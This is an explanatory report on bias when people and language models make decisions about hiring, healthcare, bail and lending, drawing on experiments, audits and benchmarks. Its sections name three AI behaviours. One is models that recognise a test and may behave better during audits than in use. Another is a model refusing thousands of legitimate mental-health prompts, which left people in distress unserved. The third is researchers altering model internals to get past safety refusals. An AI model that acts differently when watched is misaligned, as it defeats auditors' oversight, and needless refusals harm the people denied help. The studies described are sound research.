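Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to screen CVs for 16 occupations. The analysis covers the 528 who gave usable data. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and another two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Other raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was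 plainly unsuitable, so an attentive participant had to pick either both white candidates and one of the other two, or one white candidate and both of the other two.

In the first round, participants had no advice. In the later rounds, they saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI system, that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. The severely biased recommendations were all for candidates of one race.

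A participant who picks both white candidates and one of the two others selects 100% of one group and 50% of the other, a selection rate gap of 50 percentage points. If participants pick this way with probability p, the expected gap is 50 × (2p − 1). The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were as follows.

| Advice | Probability of favouring white candidates | Implied selection rate gap (white minus other) |
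|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | −1 point |
| Balanced | 49% | −1 point |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 25 points |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 40 points |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25% | −25 points |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 9% | −41 points |

Participants who showed no racial preference of their own adopted the preference in the advice, whichever race it favored. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ detectably from the recommendations. They resisted a little when the bias was severe, following the recommendations about 90% of the time.

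Doubting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor still moved by about 45 points when the advice severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs. Participants who said the advice had not mattered to them moved only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but 49 points when it contradicted them. People may spot bias more easily when it fits a familiar prejudice.

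The experiment probably shows the advice at its most influential, because the candidates were equally good. Following the recommendation settled an otherwise arbitrary choice and didn't mean accepting a worse candidate. Participants might have resisted more if they could see that the system had passed over a much better candidate.

### Clinicians, and the wording of advice

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and randomly varied whether a summary described him as white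 or Black and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some respondents had no advice, and others had advice from a language model. For some of those with advice, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, using just 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction (the model thinks you should call the police) or a flag (the model has flagged this call for risk of violence). The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference and a higher figure means more calls to the police.

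| | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black v. white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black v. white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of Black men. Clinical experience did not visibly reduce the effect of the biased instructions.

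The flags contained the same information as the instructions, but respondents didn't follow the biased flags. This is the most encouraging result in the experiments on design, though it comes from one study and, given the published margins of error, the benefit is clearer for religion than for race. The softer wording also weakened good advice. Clinicians paid less attention to the unbiased model's flags than to its instructions, and non-experts showed no clear response to its flags. Adam and colleagues concede that stating race and religion outright may have put respondents on their guard, so the lack of bias they showed without advice may not carry over to real calls.

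Explaining an AI's predictions has helped less than changing how its advice is worded. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 American states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

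The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI help. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss, with a margin of error from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

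This trial measured accuracy, not gaps between groups, but a model that errs systematically for one kind of patient will harm those patients most if clinicians follow it. A smaller study also found that explanations helped little, this time with a helpful model. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and explanations added less than one percentage point.

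### The same score, used differently by race

Green and Chen tested whether people use a risk score unevenly even when the score itself is reasonable. They trained a model on American court records to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. Its scores were well calibrated and did not use race. They asked 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to each estimate this risk for 25 defendants from short profiles that included race. They randomly assigned 304 of these people to see the model's score as well.

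For each defendant, let c be the average estimate from people who did not see the score, t the average from people who did, and r the score itself. Then

influence of the score = (t − c) / (r − c).

Suppose people without the score estimate a 40% risk, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 46%. The second estimate is 6 points higher than the first, out of a possible 10, so the score's influence is 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that people ignored the score, and 1 that they adopted it.

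The scores had an average influence of 0.61 on participants' predictions. Scores below people's unaided estimates had almost the same influence for both races. Scores above those estimates had an influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so participants gave more weight to a higher score when the defendant was Black. They also adjusted the score upward in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not explain these upward adjustments once Green and Chen controlled for criminal history. The score already included earlier arrests and convictions, and participants seem to have counted them again.

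Green and Chen express the difference in influence as 25.9%, which sounds larger than its effect on risk estimates. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, seeing it raised the estimated risk by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. The disparity was clearer across all adjustments, with participants ending up on average 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 below it for white defendants.

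Seeing the score still cut the overall false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, and the relative improvement was about the same for both races. But the score alone had a false positive rate of 10.1%, so adding human judgment made the predictions less accurate as well as less even-handed. Participants were also poor judges of when to overrule the score. Their ratings of its accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how it had performed on their cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

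Risk scores may also lead officials to focus on risk at the expense of other goals, a concern Green and Chen (2020) raise in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. According to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on their experiments, participants who saw scores became more averse to risk.

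### Judges in Virginia and elsewhere

Judges have training that online participants lack, and they are accountable for their decisions. To keep low-risk offenders out of prison, Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for non-violent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid prison or jail. These defendants were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

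Judges paid attention to the score but often did not follow it. They diverted fewer than half of the defendants it recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration for these offences did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

The judges did partly correct one disparity. The score rated young people as high-risk, whereas courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation of full compliance. The correction also had a drawback, because Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate in the published version of the study that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, while lengthening young people's sentences.

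The judges did less well on race. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Green and Chen saw the same uneven use of advice online, but here it affected real sentences.

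Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could be used only to authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter after it was introduced. Judges told researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given judges political cover for leniency they already favoured.

From 2011, Kentucky required its courts to consider risk scores before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back down. Researchers disagree about whether the scores affected racial disparities. One analysis that Green and Chen cite found no effect in Kentucky, while another, which they cite in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), found that judges' use of the scores increased disparities.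 The same paper cites evidence from Broward County, the source of ProPublica's COMPAS data, that judges penalised Black defendants more than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

### Recruiters who improved on the model

The best field evidence of people correcting a model comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies for which Jobindex recruiters looked for candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them before searching the CV database, or go straight to the search.

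Kaya and Bogers calculated what share of the women in the database the recruiter or model picked, then divided it by the corresponding share for men. A ratio of 1 means statistical parity, with women and men picked at the same rate.

| Candidates | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| The model's top picks, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
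| People whom the same recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted when they used the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who reviewed the list picked a more balanced group than the model's own top choices. The model's top picks for the same vacancies had a ratio of 0.71, so an easier mix of jobs cannot explain the difference. The recruiters are unlikely to have balanced the group deliberately, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender. Perhaps they judged relevance differently from the model, which may have learned from years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

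Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and the model together made more balanced picks (0.85) than recruiters alone (0.81) or the model alone (0.70). The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the model's list. The model's own picks were somewhat more balanced on vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than on those where they skipped it (roughly 0.68, estimated from the overall average), so the vacancies probably differed. These ratios also compare picks with everyone in the database, not with people qualified for the job, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

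Reviewers can also make biased choices from a fair list. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment by Andi Peng and colleagues, in which people chose from AI-generated shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others people's own preferences were strong enough to bring it back.

### Order, presentation and training

Many people suggest having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's, but there is little evidence for this here. Of the people in Green and Chen's first experiment who described their method, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, and 58 formed their own view first. The two groups were equally accurate, but the comparison is weak because people chose their own method. At Jobindex, recruiters who looked at the model's list first then made more balanced searches of their own, which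 doesn't support the idea that seeing the model's output first always does harm.

In their second experiment, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting a risk score and structuring the decision, for both bail and loan decisions. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate, but none eliminated racial bias in how people used the score or led them to rely on it more when it was performing well.

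Training has some promise. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, either before or after screening CVs. Employers already use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening made stereotypical choices less often, by about 13 percentage points. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons between groups was. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work as well. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts beyond the session. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, did not want to put all the responsibility on users, and also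 called on developers to reduce bias in their systems and on policymakers to act.

### From experiments to working professionals

Online participants are not always careful. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of their 2,300 screening rounds (15%) because the participant had picked the obviously unsuitable candidate. But inattention can't fully explain why people follow biased advice, since clinicians also followed it in both medical experiments, and Adam and colleagues found almost identical effects on clinicians and non-experts.

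Time and incentives are a bigger difference. An experiment lasts perhaps half an hour and affects no real applicant or patient, while Virginia's judges had years to assess their score and had their own reasons to depart from it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that advice can create a disparity among people who would not otherwise show one, but they may overstate how closely experienced professionals follow that advice. They may also understate the problem where a system is usually right. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

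An organisation therefore cannot count human review as a safeguard until someone has tested it where it will be used. The organisation can record the system's recommendations and the reviewers' decisions, as Jobindex did, and compare them by group. If it also withholds the recommendations in a random sample of cases, it can see whether reviewers decide more fairly with or without them.

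## Testing language models for bias in decisions

In most experiments on human reviewers, researchers biased the advice on purpose. A different kind of experiment tests whether ordinary language models give biased advice, and in whose favour. The results have changed since 2023 and vary with the task, the wording of the question and even the order in which the candidates appear.

### How a paired audit works

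One test for bias is the adverse impact ratio, which is a model's selection rate for one group of real applicants divided by its rate for another. The ratio is hard to interpret because applicants also differ in schooling and experience. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes a study of 11 language models in which the ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers switched to a paired audit, in which they changed only the candidate's name and pronouns.

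Economists first used paired audits on human employers, by posting fictitious CVs in reply to job adverts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the method to language models as follows:

1. Take a real job advert and invent a candidate for it, with an education, a work history and an age.
2. Make two copies of the profile. Give one a name that is distinctively white in the United States and the other a name that is distinctively Black.
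3. Show the model the advert and one copy, tell it to act as a hiring manager, and ask whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. Do the same with the other copy in a separate conversation.
4. Count the pairs in which the two answers differ. Let b be the number in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does.
5. Test whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain.

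With N pairs, the gap between the two callback rates is

gap = (b − c) / N.

Pairs that get the same answer twice add nothing to the gap, and the usual test for the last step, McNemar's, leaves them out:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If the model had no overall preference for either group's names, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443 out of 24,024 pairs. The gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² was about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, so the gap was 0.14 points the other way and χ² was 0.6, which is no evidence of bias in either direction.

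### Fourteen models screening applications

Gao and colleagues ran this audit on 14 models from eight developers, with four pairs for each of 6,006 entry-level US job adverts. They also compared men's and women's names on 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male candidates, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female ones. The second and fourth columns come from the race audit.

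| Model | Candidates advanced | Race gap (points) | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
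| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Seven of the other thirteen models clearly favoured Black names. Gemini and Grok had racial gaps so small that they could arise by chance when fourteen models are tested at once, and the remaining four had no detectable racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender audit favoured women, though Gemma did so only marginally.

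Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that post-training, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers they want, first pushed models past neutrality and then moved them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with racial gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But the panel includes only one model from 2023, which is too few to show how models in general behaved that year. The newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, so developers are not all converging on zero. The study also did not compare any model before and after post-training, so the explanation is untested.

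Independent evidence supports the direction of the later results. In the study that Knowledge at Wharton describes, the models also rated women and minority candidates slightly higher than white men. This held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or described the job's district as mostly white instead of diverse.

A model can have a small racial gap and still make many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, but in about one pair in nine it gave different answers for two candidates who were identical except for their names. These differences nearly cancelled out between the races, but some rejected candidates would have had an interview under another name. It is unclear how much of this instability is related to race, because the audit did not include pairs of names from the same group as a control.

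### How human employers compare

The closest human comparison is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies, up to eight per vacancy. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 points after adjusting for other details of the application. Gao and colleagues put the human gap at 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased than employers, but the model's gap was about the same as the published 2.1 points.

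Gaps of the same size in percentage points can differ in severity, though. Kline and colleagues estimate that a Black name lowered the odds of contact by roughly 12%. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nearly everyone, turning away about 8% of white-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones, so the Black-named candidates had about 23% lower odds of advancing.

Kline and colleagues also found that the fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly therefore has a reasonable chance of better treatment elsewhere. If many employers screened with the same model, even a small bias in it would affect the applicant's chances at all of them.

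### Why the results depend on the question

In their audit, Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers and turned off randomness. They also turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini. An employer might instead want a score or a written assessment, and might leave reasoning on. These choices can change decisions a great deal. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on real CVs. Asking the models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the prompt and on how the CV indicated gender.

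The models that Gao and colleagues tested also advanced very different shares of candidates, from 13% to 91%. With the same instructions, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, and the paper does not explain why. An employer with room for ten interviews would have to be much stricter than most of these models. A gap between groups measured when a model advances 91% of candidates is a poor guide to the gap when it advances 5%, because different candidates are then close to the cut-off.

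A model can also be biased towards a group on one question about a CV and against it on another. Gerszberg and colleagues asked each model to rate a candidate's qualifications, decide whether to hire them, and name a salary. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with an identical CV, and they usually rated her as better qualified. Yet most of them offered her less money, so anyone who tested only the hiring decisions would have wrongly concluded that the models simply favoured women. The overall pay gap was small, under 3 cents in the dollar even for the model with the widest gap.

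Comparing candidates side by side tends to produce larger gaps than judging them one at a time. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, tested 20 models by having them choose between two people in 24 situations. Being chosen was good for the person in half of the situations, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each person came with a document, such as a letter of application, headed with a name and a gender. The models saw every pair of documents twice, with the names and genders swapped the second time.

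A model that paid attention only to the documents would choose the same document both times, and so would choose women exactly half the time. If it chooses the woman both times in a share W of the pairs and the man both times in a share M, then

share of choices that go to women = 50% + (W − M)/2.

When being chosen was good, the models picked women 56.4% of the time. Removing the line that stated the gender, but leaving the names, lowered this only to 54.1%. When being chosen was bad, the models picked men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. They also showed no significant preference in the two medical situations, emergency treatment and organ transplants. Ethnicity had very little effect. The order of the documents had a larger effect than gender. When being chosen was good, the models picked the first person listed 57.2% of the time.

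Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when they compared two CVs but treated men and women almost equally when they judged each CV on its own. The same small bias could produce both results. Suppose a model scores candidates out of 10 and adds 0.1 for a woman's name. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7, the name matters only for women who would otherwise have scored between 6.9 and 7. If the model must choose between an equally good man and woman, the 0.1 decides every case. Small biases therefore affect more decisions when employers use a model to rank a shortlist of similar people than when they use it to screen out unsuitable applicants.

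### Medical decisions

Paired results are harder to interpret in medicine, where a patient's circumstances can properly affect their care. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which the New York hospital group's researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds but identical clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. Some also recommended mental health assessments because of the patient's background rather than any medical need. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which reviews the study, these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained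 after correction for the number of comparisons.

In an earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 500 invented cases. They asked each model how urgent the case was, what further tests it needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The differences were largest for mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no background given, and 41% more likely for a transgender man. On urgency, only two of the nine models differed significantly between groups, by about 3%, and both rated a disadvantaged group as more urgent.

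Some of these differences could be clinically justified. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient when she would send a similar patient who has a home back there to rest. It is much harder to think of a clinical reason to give richer patients more scans. A paired audit can detect both differences, but deciding which is a fault takes clinical judgment about each background and each question.

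The CV audits mainly varied race and sex, and mostly found small gaps. In the medical study, the largest gaps involved housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. A model could therefore do well in an audit for race and still treat other groups very differently.

### What a benchmark score measures

Many bias tests do not ask the model to make a decision about a person. The best known is BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A question might mention a 24-year-old and a 78-year-old in a computer shop and ask which is bad with technology. If the text does not indicate who it is, the right answer is that it is impossible to know. Another version includes the answer in the text and tests whether the model gives that answer even when it contradicts the stereotype.

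OpenAI and Anthropic both published BBQ results in 2025 in system cards, the reports they release with new models, with separate accuracy figures for the two kinds of question. These figures show whether a model draws stereotyped conclusions when it could answer "unknown", but not how it would rank ten job applicants, a task where "unknown" is not an option.

Models with high scores on such tests can still make very different decisions for different groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is completely fair, on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical yes-or-no decisions about people. GPT-4o is also the model that recommended mental health assessments much more often for homeless patients. The same paper introduced eight benchmarks that test whether a model recognises when a difference between groups is relevant,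 and the models that scored best on the older tests did not necessarily do well on them. A model trained to always ignore group differences can score well on BBQ but be of little help to a doctor who needs to know when a patient's background matters.

A model can also get a good score by refusing to answer. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 declined to choose in 98% of its answers to BBQ, so at most 2% could follow a stereotype, whatever associations the model had learned.

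To see what refusals conceal, Himelstein and colleagues wrote 4,800 blunt questions, such as which of ten nationalities is most likely to make a strong job candidate. They put these to ten open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. The paper gives figures for five of the models, which answered between 13% and 49% of the questions. After the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make refusals less likely, the same five answered at least 94%.

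The answers were often heavily skewed. Llama-3.1-8B chose Americans as strong job candidates about 91% of the time and Black people as likely reoffenders about 56% of the time, where an even spread over ten groups would give 10% each. To check whether the alteration itself had created the bias, the researchers ran the BBQ benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B with and without it, and the bias scores barely changed.

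Himelstein and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses bias without removing it, and their evidence for that is good. It is much less certain whether the suppressed associations affect real decisions. Gao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B in their CV audit, where it had the largest gap of all in favour of Black names, the opposite of what the hidden association would suggest. A model should not lose marks for refusing to say which race is most criminal, since that is the right response. But a score that consists mostly of refusals is no evidence about tasks the model doesn't refuse, and models rarely refuse to screen a CV.

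### Weighting tests by harm

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried to bring tests closer to real uses. They ran eight models through twelve tests from nine fields and gave each test a weight (w) according to the harm that bias could do there. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count three times, while education, recommendations and translation count twice. News summaries and general chatbots, the category that includes BBQ, count once. Each test gives a fairness score (s) between 0 and 1, and the overall score is

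HALF = 100 × (sum of w × s) / (sum of w).

Six of the twelve tests are in the top category, so they determine two-thirds of the result. The table gives five models' scores on each of four tests, where a higher score means a fairer model.

| Model | BBQ | CV screening | Human-rights cases | Mental health posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
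| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The three small Llama models had the lowest scores of the eight models on both BBQ and CV screening, so BBQ scores were somewhat predictive of CV-screening scores. But the Llama models had the highest fairness scores on the human-rights cases. Mekky and colleagues suggest that stronger legal reasoning may make a model more sensitive to demographic details. The Llama models' low accuracy on these cases seems a more likely explanation. They scored between 12% and 25% on a measure of accuracy, while the other five models scored between 46% and 60%. The fairness score for this test depends on how much accuracy differs between groups. A model that gets nearly every case wrong has little room to do worse for one group than another, so fairness scores of this kind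 mean little without accuracy scores.

Refusals also affect these scores, but in the opposite direction from BBQ. In another mental health test, Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, often because the text mentioned a minor. Mekky and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which lowered the model's fairness score. Counting them this way seems right for a service meant to identify people in distress, since a refusal leaves the person without help.

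Weighting by harm is sensible, but it made little difference here. Mekky and colleagues report that it substantially changed the ranking of the models. However, the unweighted totals they compare against do not match the averages of the twelve scores they publish. For Claude Sonnet 4, they give a total of 76.3, while the scores average about 61. With the correct averages, the weighting moves no model by more than one place.

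In *HALF*, a model's bias in one field was a poor guide to its bias in another. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.77 for film recommendations and 0.10 for classifying mental health posts, and only the second figure matters to a clinic choosing a model. An organisation with a particular use in mind may therefore not need an overall score.

### Do models behave differently in a bias test?

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models material from 13 benchmarks and from ordinary use, and asked which was which. Given one test and one genuine request, the models would rank the test as more test-like over 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model also behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit will understate its bias.

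A language model does not always behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. In another study it cites, models behaved much as usual even when their output mentioned that they might be in a test.

The closest evidence on bias, from *Value Leakage* (2026), points the other way, though it concerns answers slanted towards a model's own values rather than bias against demographic groups. Adding a sentence that told the model the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behaviour greatly reduced the slant in almost all the models tested. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had not been silently treating the original prompts as tests, because otherwise the extra sentence should have changed nothing.

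An auditor could run the same check on a CV audit with little extra work. If the added sentence shrinks the gap, the version without it is probably closer to how the model behaves in use. If the sentence has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not behave differently in audits or may have recognised this one without the sentence. A bare profile with a conspicuous name and a demand for a one-word answer looks more like a published bias test than a real application.

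### A test fit for deployment

The study described by Knowledge at Wharton concludes that an audit has to match the use. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) makes a similar case and changes how models take benchmarks such as BBQ. It hides the answer options and has the model give its reasons before its answer, which is closer to how people deliberate. For an employer that wants to screen applications with a language model, the evidence so far suggests several requirements:

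- Test the exact version of the model with the instructions, documents and form of answer that staff will use. Include realistic details about the company, which have brought bias back in other experiments, and repeat the test whenever any of this changes.
- Start from the organisation's own past applications instead of invented profiles. Vary every sensitive attribute that matters for the decision, and add pairs of names from the same group to measure how often any change of name alters the answer.
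- Make the model as selective as it will be in practice. If it compares candidates, shuffle their order and average several runs, as Rozado recommends.
- Ask every question that staff will ask, including about pay.
- Count refusals and unusable answers separately for each group, instead of discarding them or treating them as fair.

The test also has to be large. If a share d of the pairs get different answers, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly

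1.96 × √(d/N).

When d is 6%, which is typical of the models in the CV audit, 200 pairs give a margin of 3.4 points. A test of that size could miss every racial gap that Gao and colleagues found. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 2,300 pairs, and the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used narrow it to about 0.3. Querying a language model is cheap, so most organisations could afford a larger test.

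A paired audit, however large, will miss a proxy elsewhere in the application. A model that marks candidates down for gaps in employment will treat a man and a woman with the same gap identically, but it will still reject more women if more of them have taken time out to raise children. To find this bias, the employer has to compare outcomes between groups of real applicants and then check whether the criterion predicts how well people do the job.

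## Changing the data, the training or the threshold

After an audit finds a disparity, the developer of a conventional predictive model can change the records the model learns from, the way it learns, or the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. In the worked example, 84% of the lender's decisions turn out to be right, and it approves 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B. The lender could try to narrow this 20-point gap in any of these three ways, and each would affect different people.

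### Better records

One option is to correct the data. Hardt and colleagues devised one of the best-known ways of adjusting thresholds, but they recommend their method only for organisations that can no longer invest in better variables and more data.

Suppose the lender checks the 700 defaults recorded in B and finds that 100 of those people had repaid. B's base rate rises from 30% to 40%, so half the difference between the groups came from clerical errors. The lender can now retrain the model on the corrected records and use them to measure its accuracy more reliably. An algorithm can't make this correction, because the data it is given doesn't show which 100 people repaid.

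Adding variables can reduce bias even when the labels are right. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a bank that does not know whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job. If family help is more common in one ethnic group, the bank may be tempted to use ethnicity as a stand-in. Asking whether the applicant has a guarantor would measure that support directly. Changing the label can also change who is selected without any adjustment for race, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues trained a hospital model on illness instead of spending.

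### Reweighing

Often an organisation suspects its records but cannot correct them. Kamiran and Calders' best-known method leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. The documentation of the software library Holistic AI gives the weight as the expected share of a kind of case divided by its observed share. For people in group a with outcome y,

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

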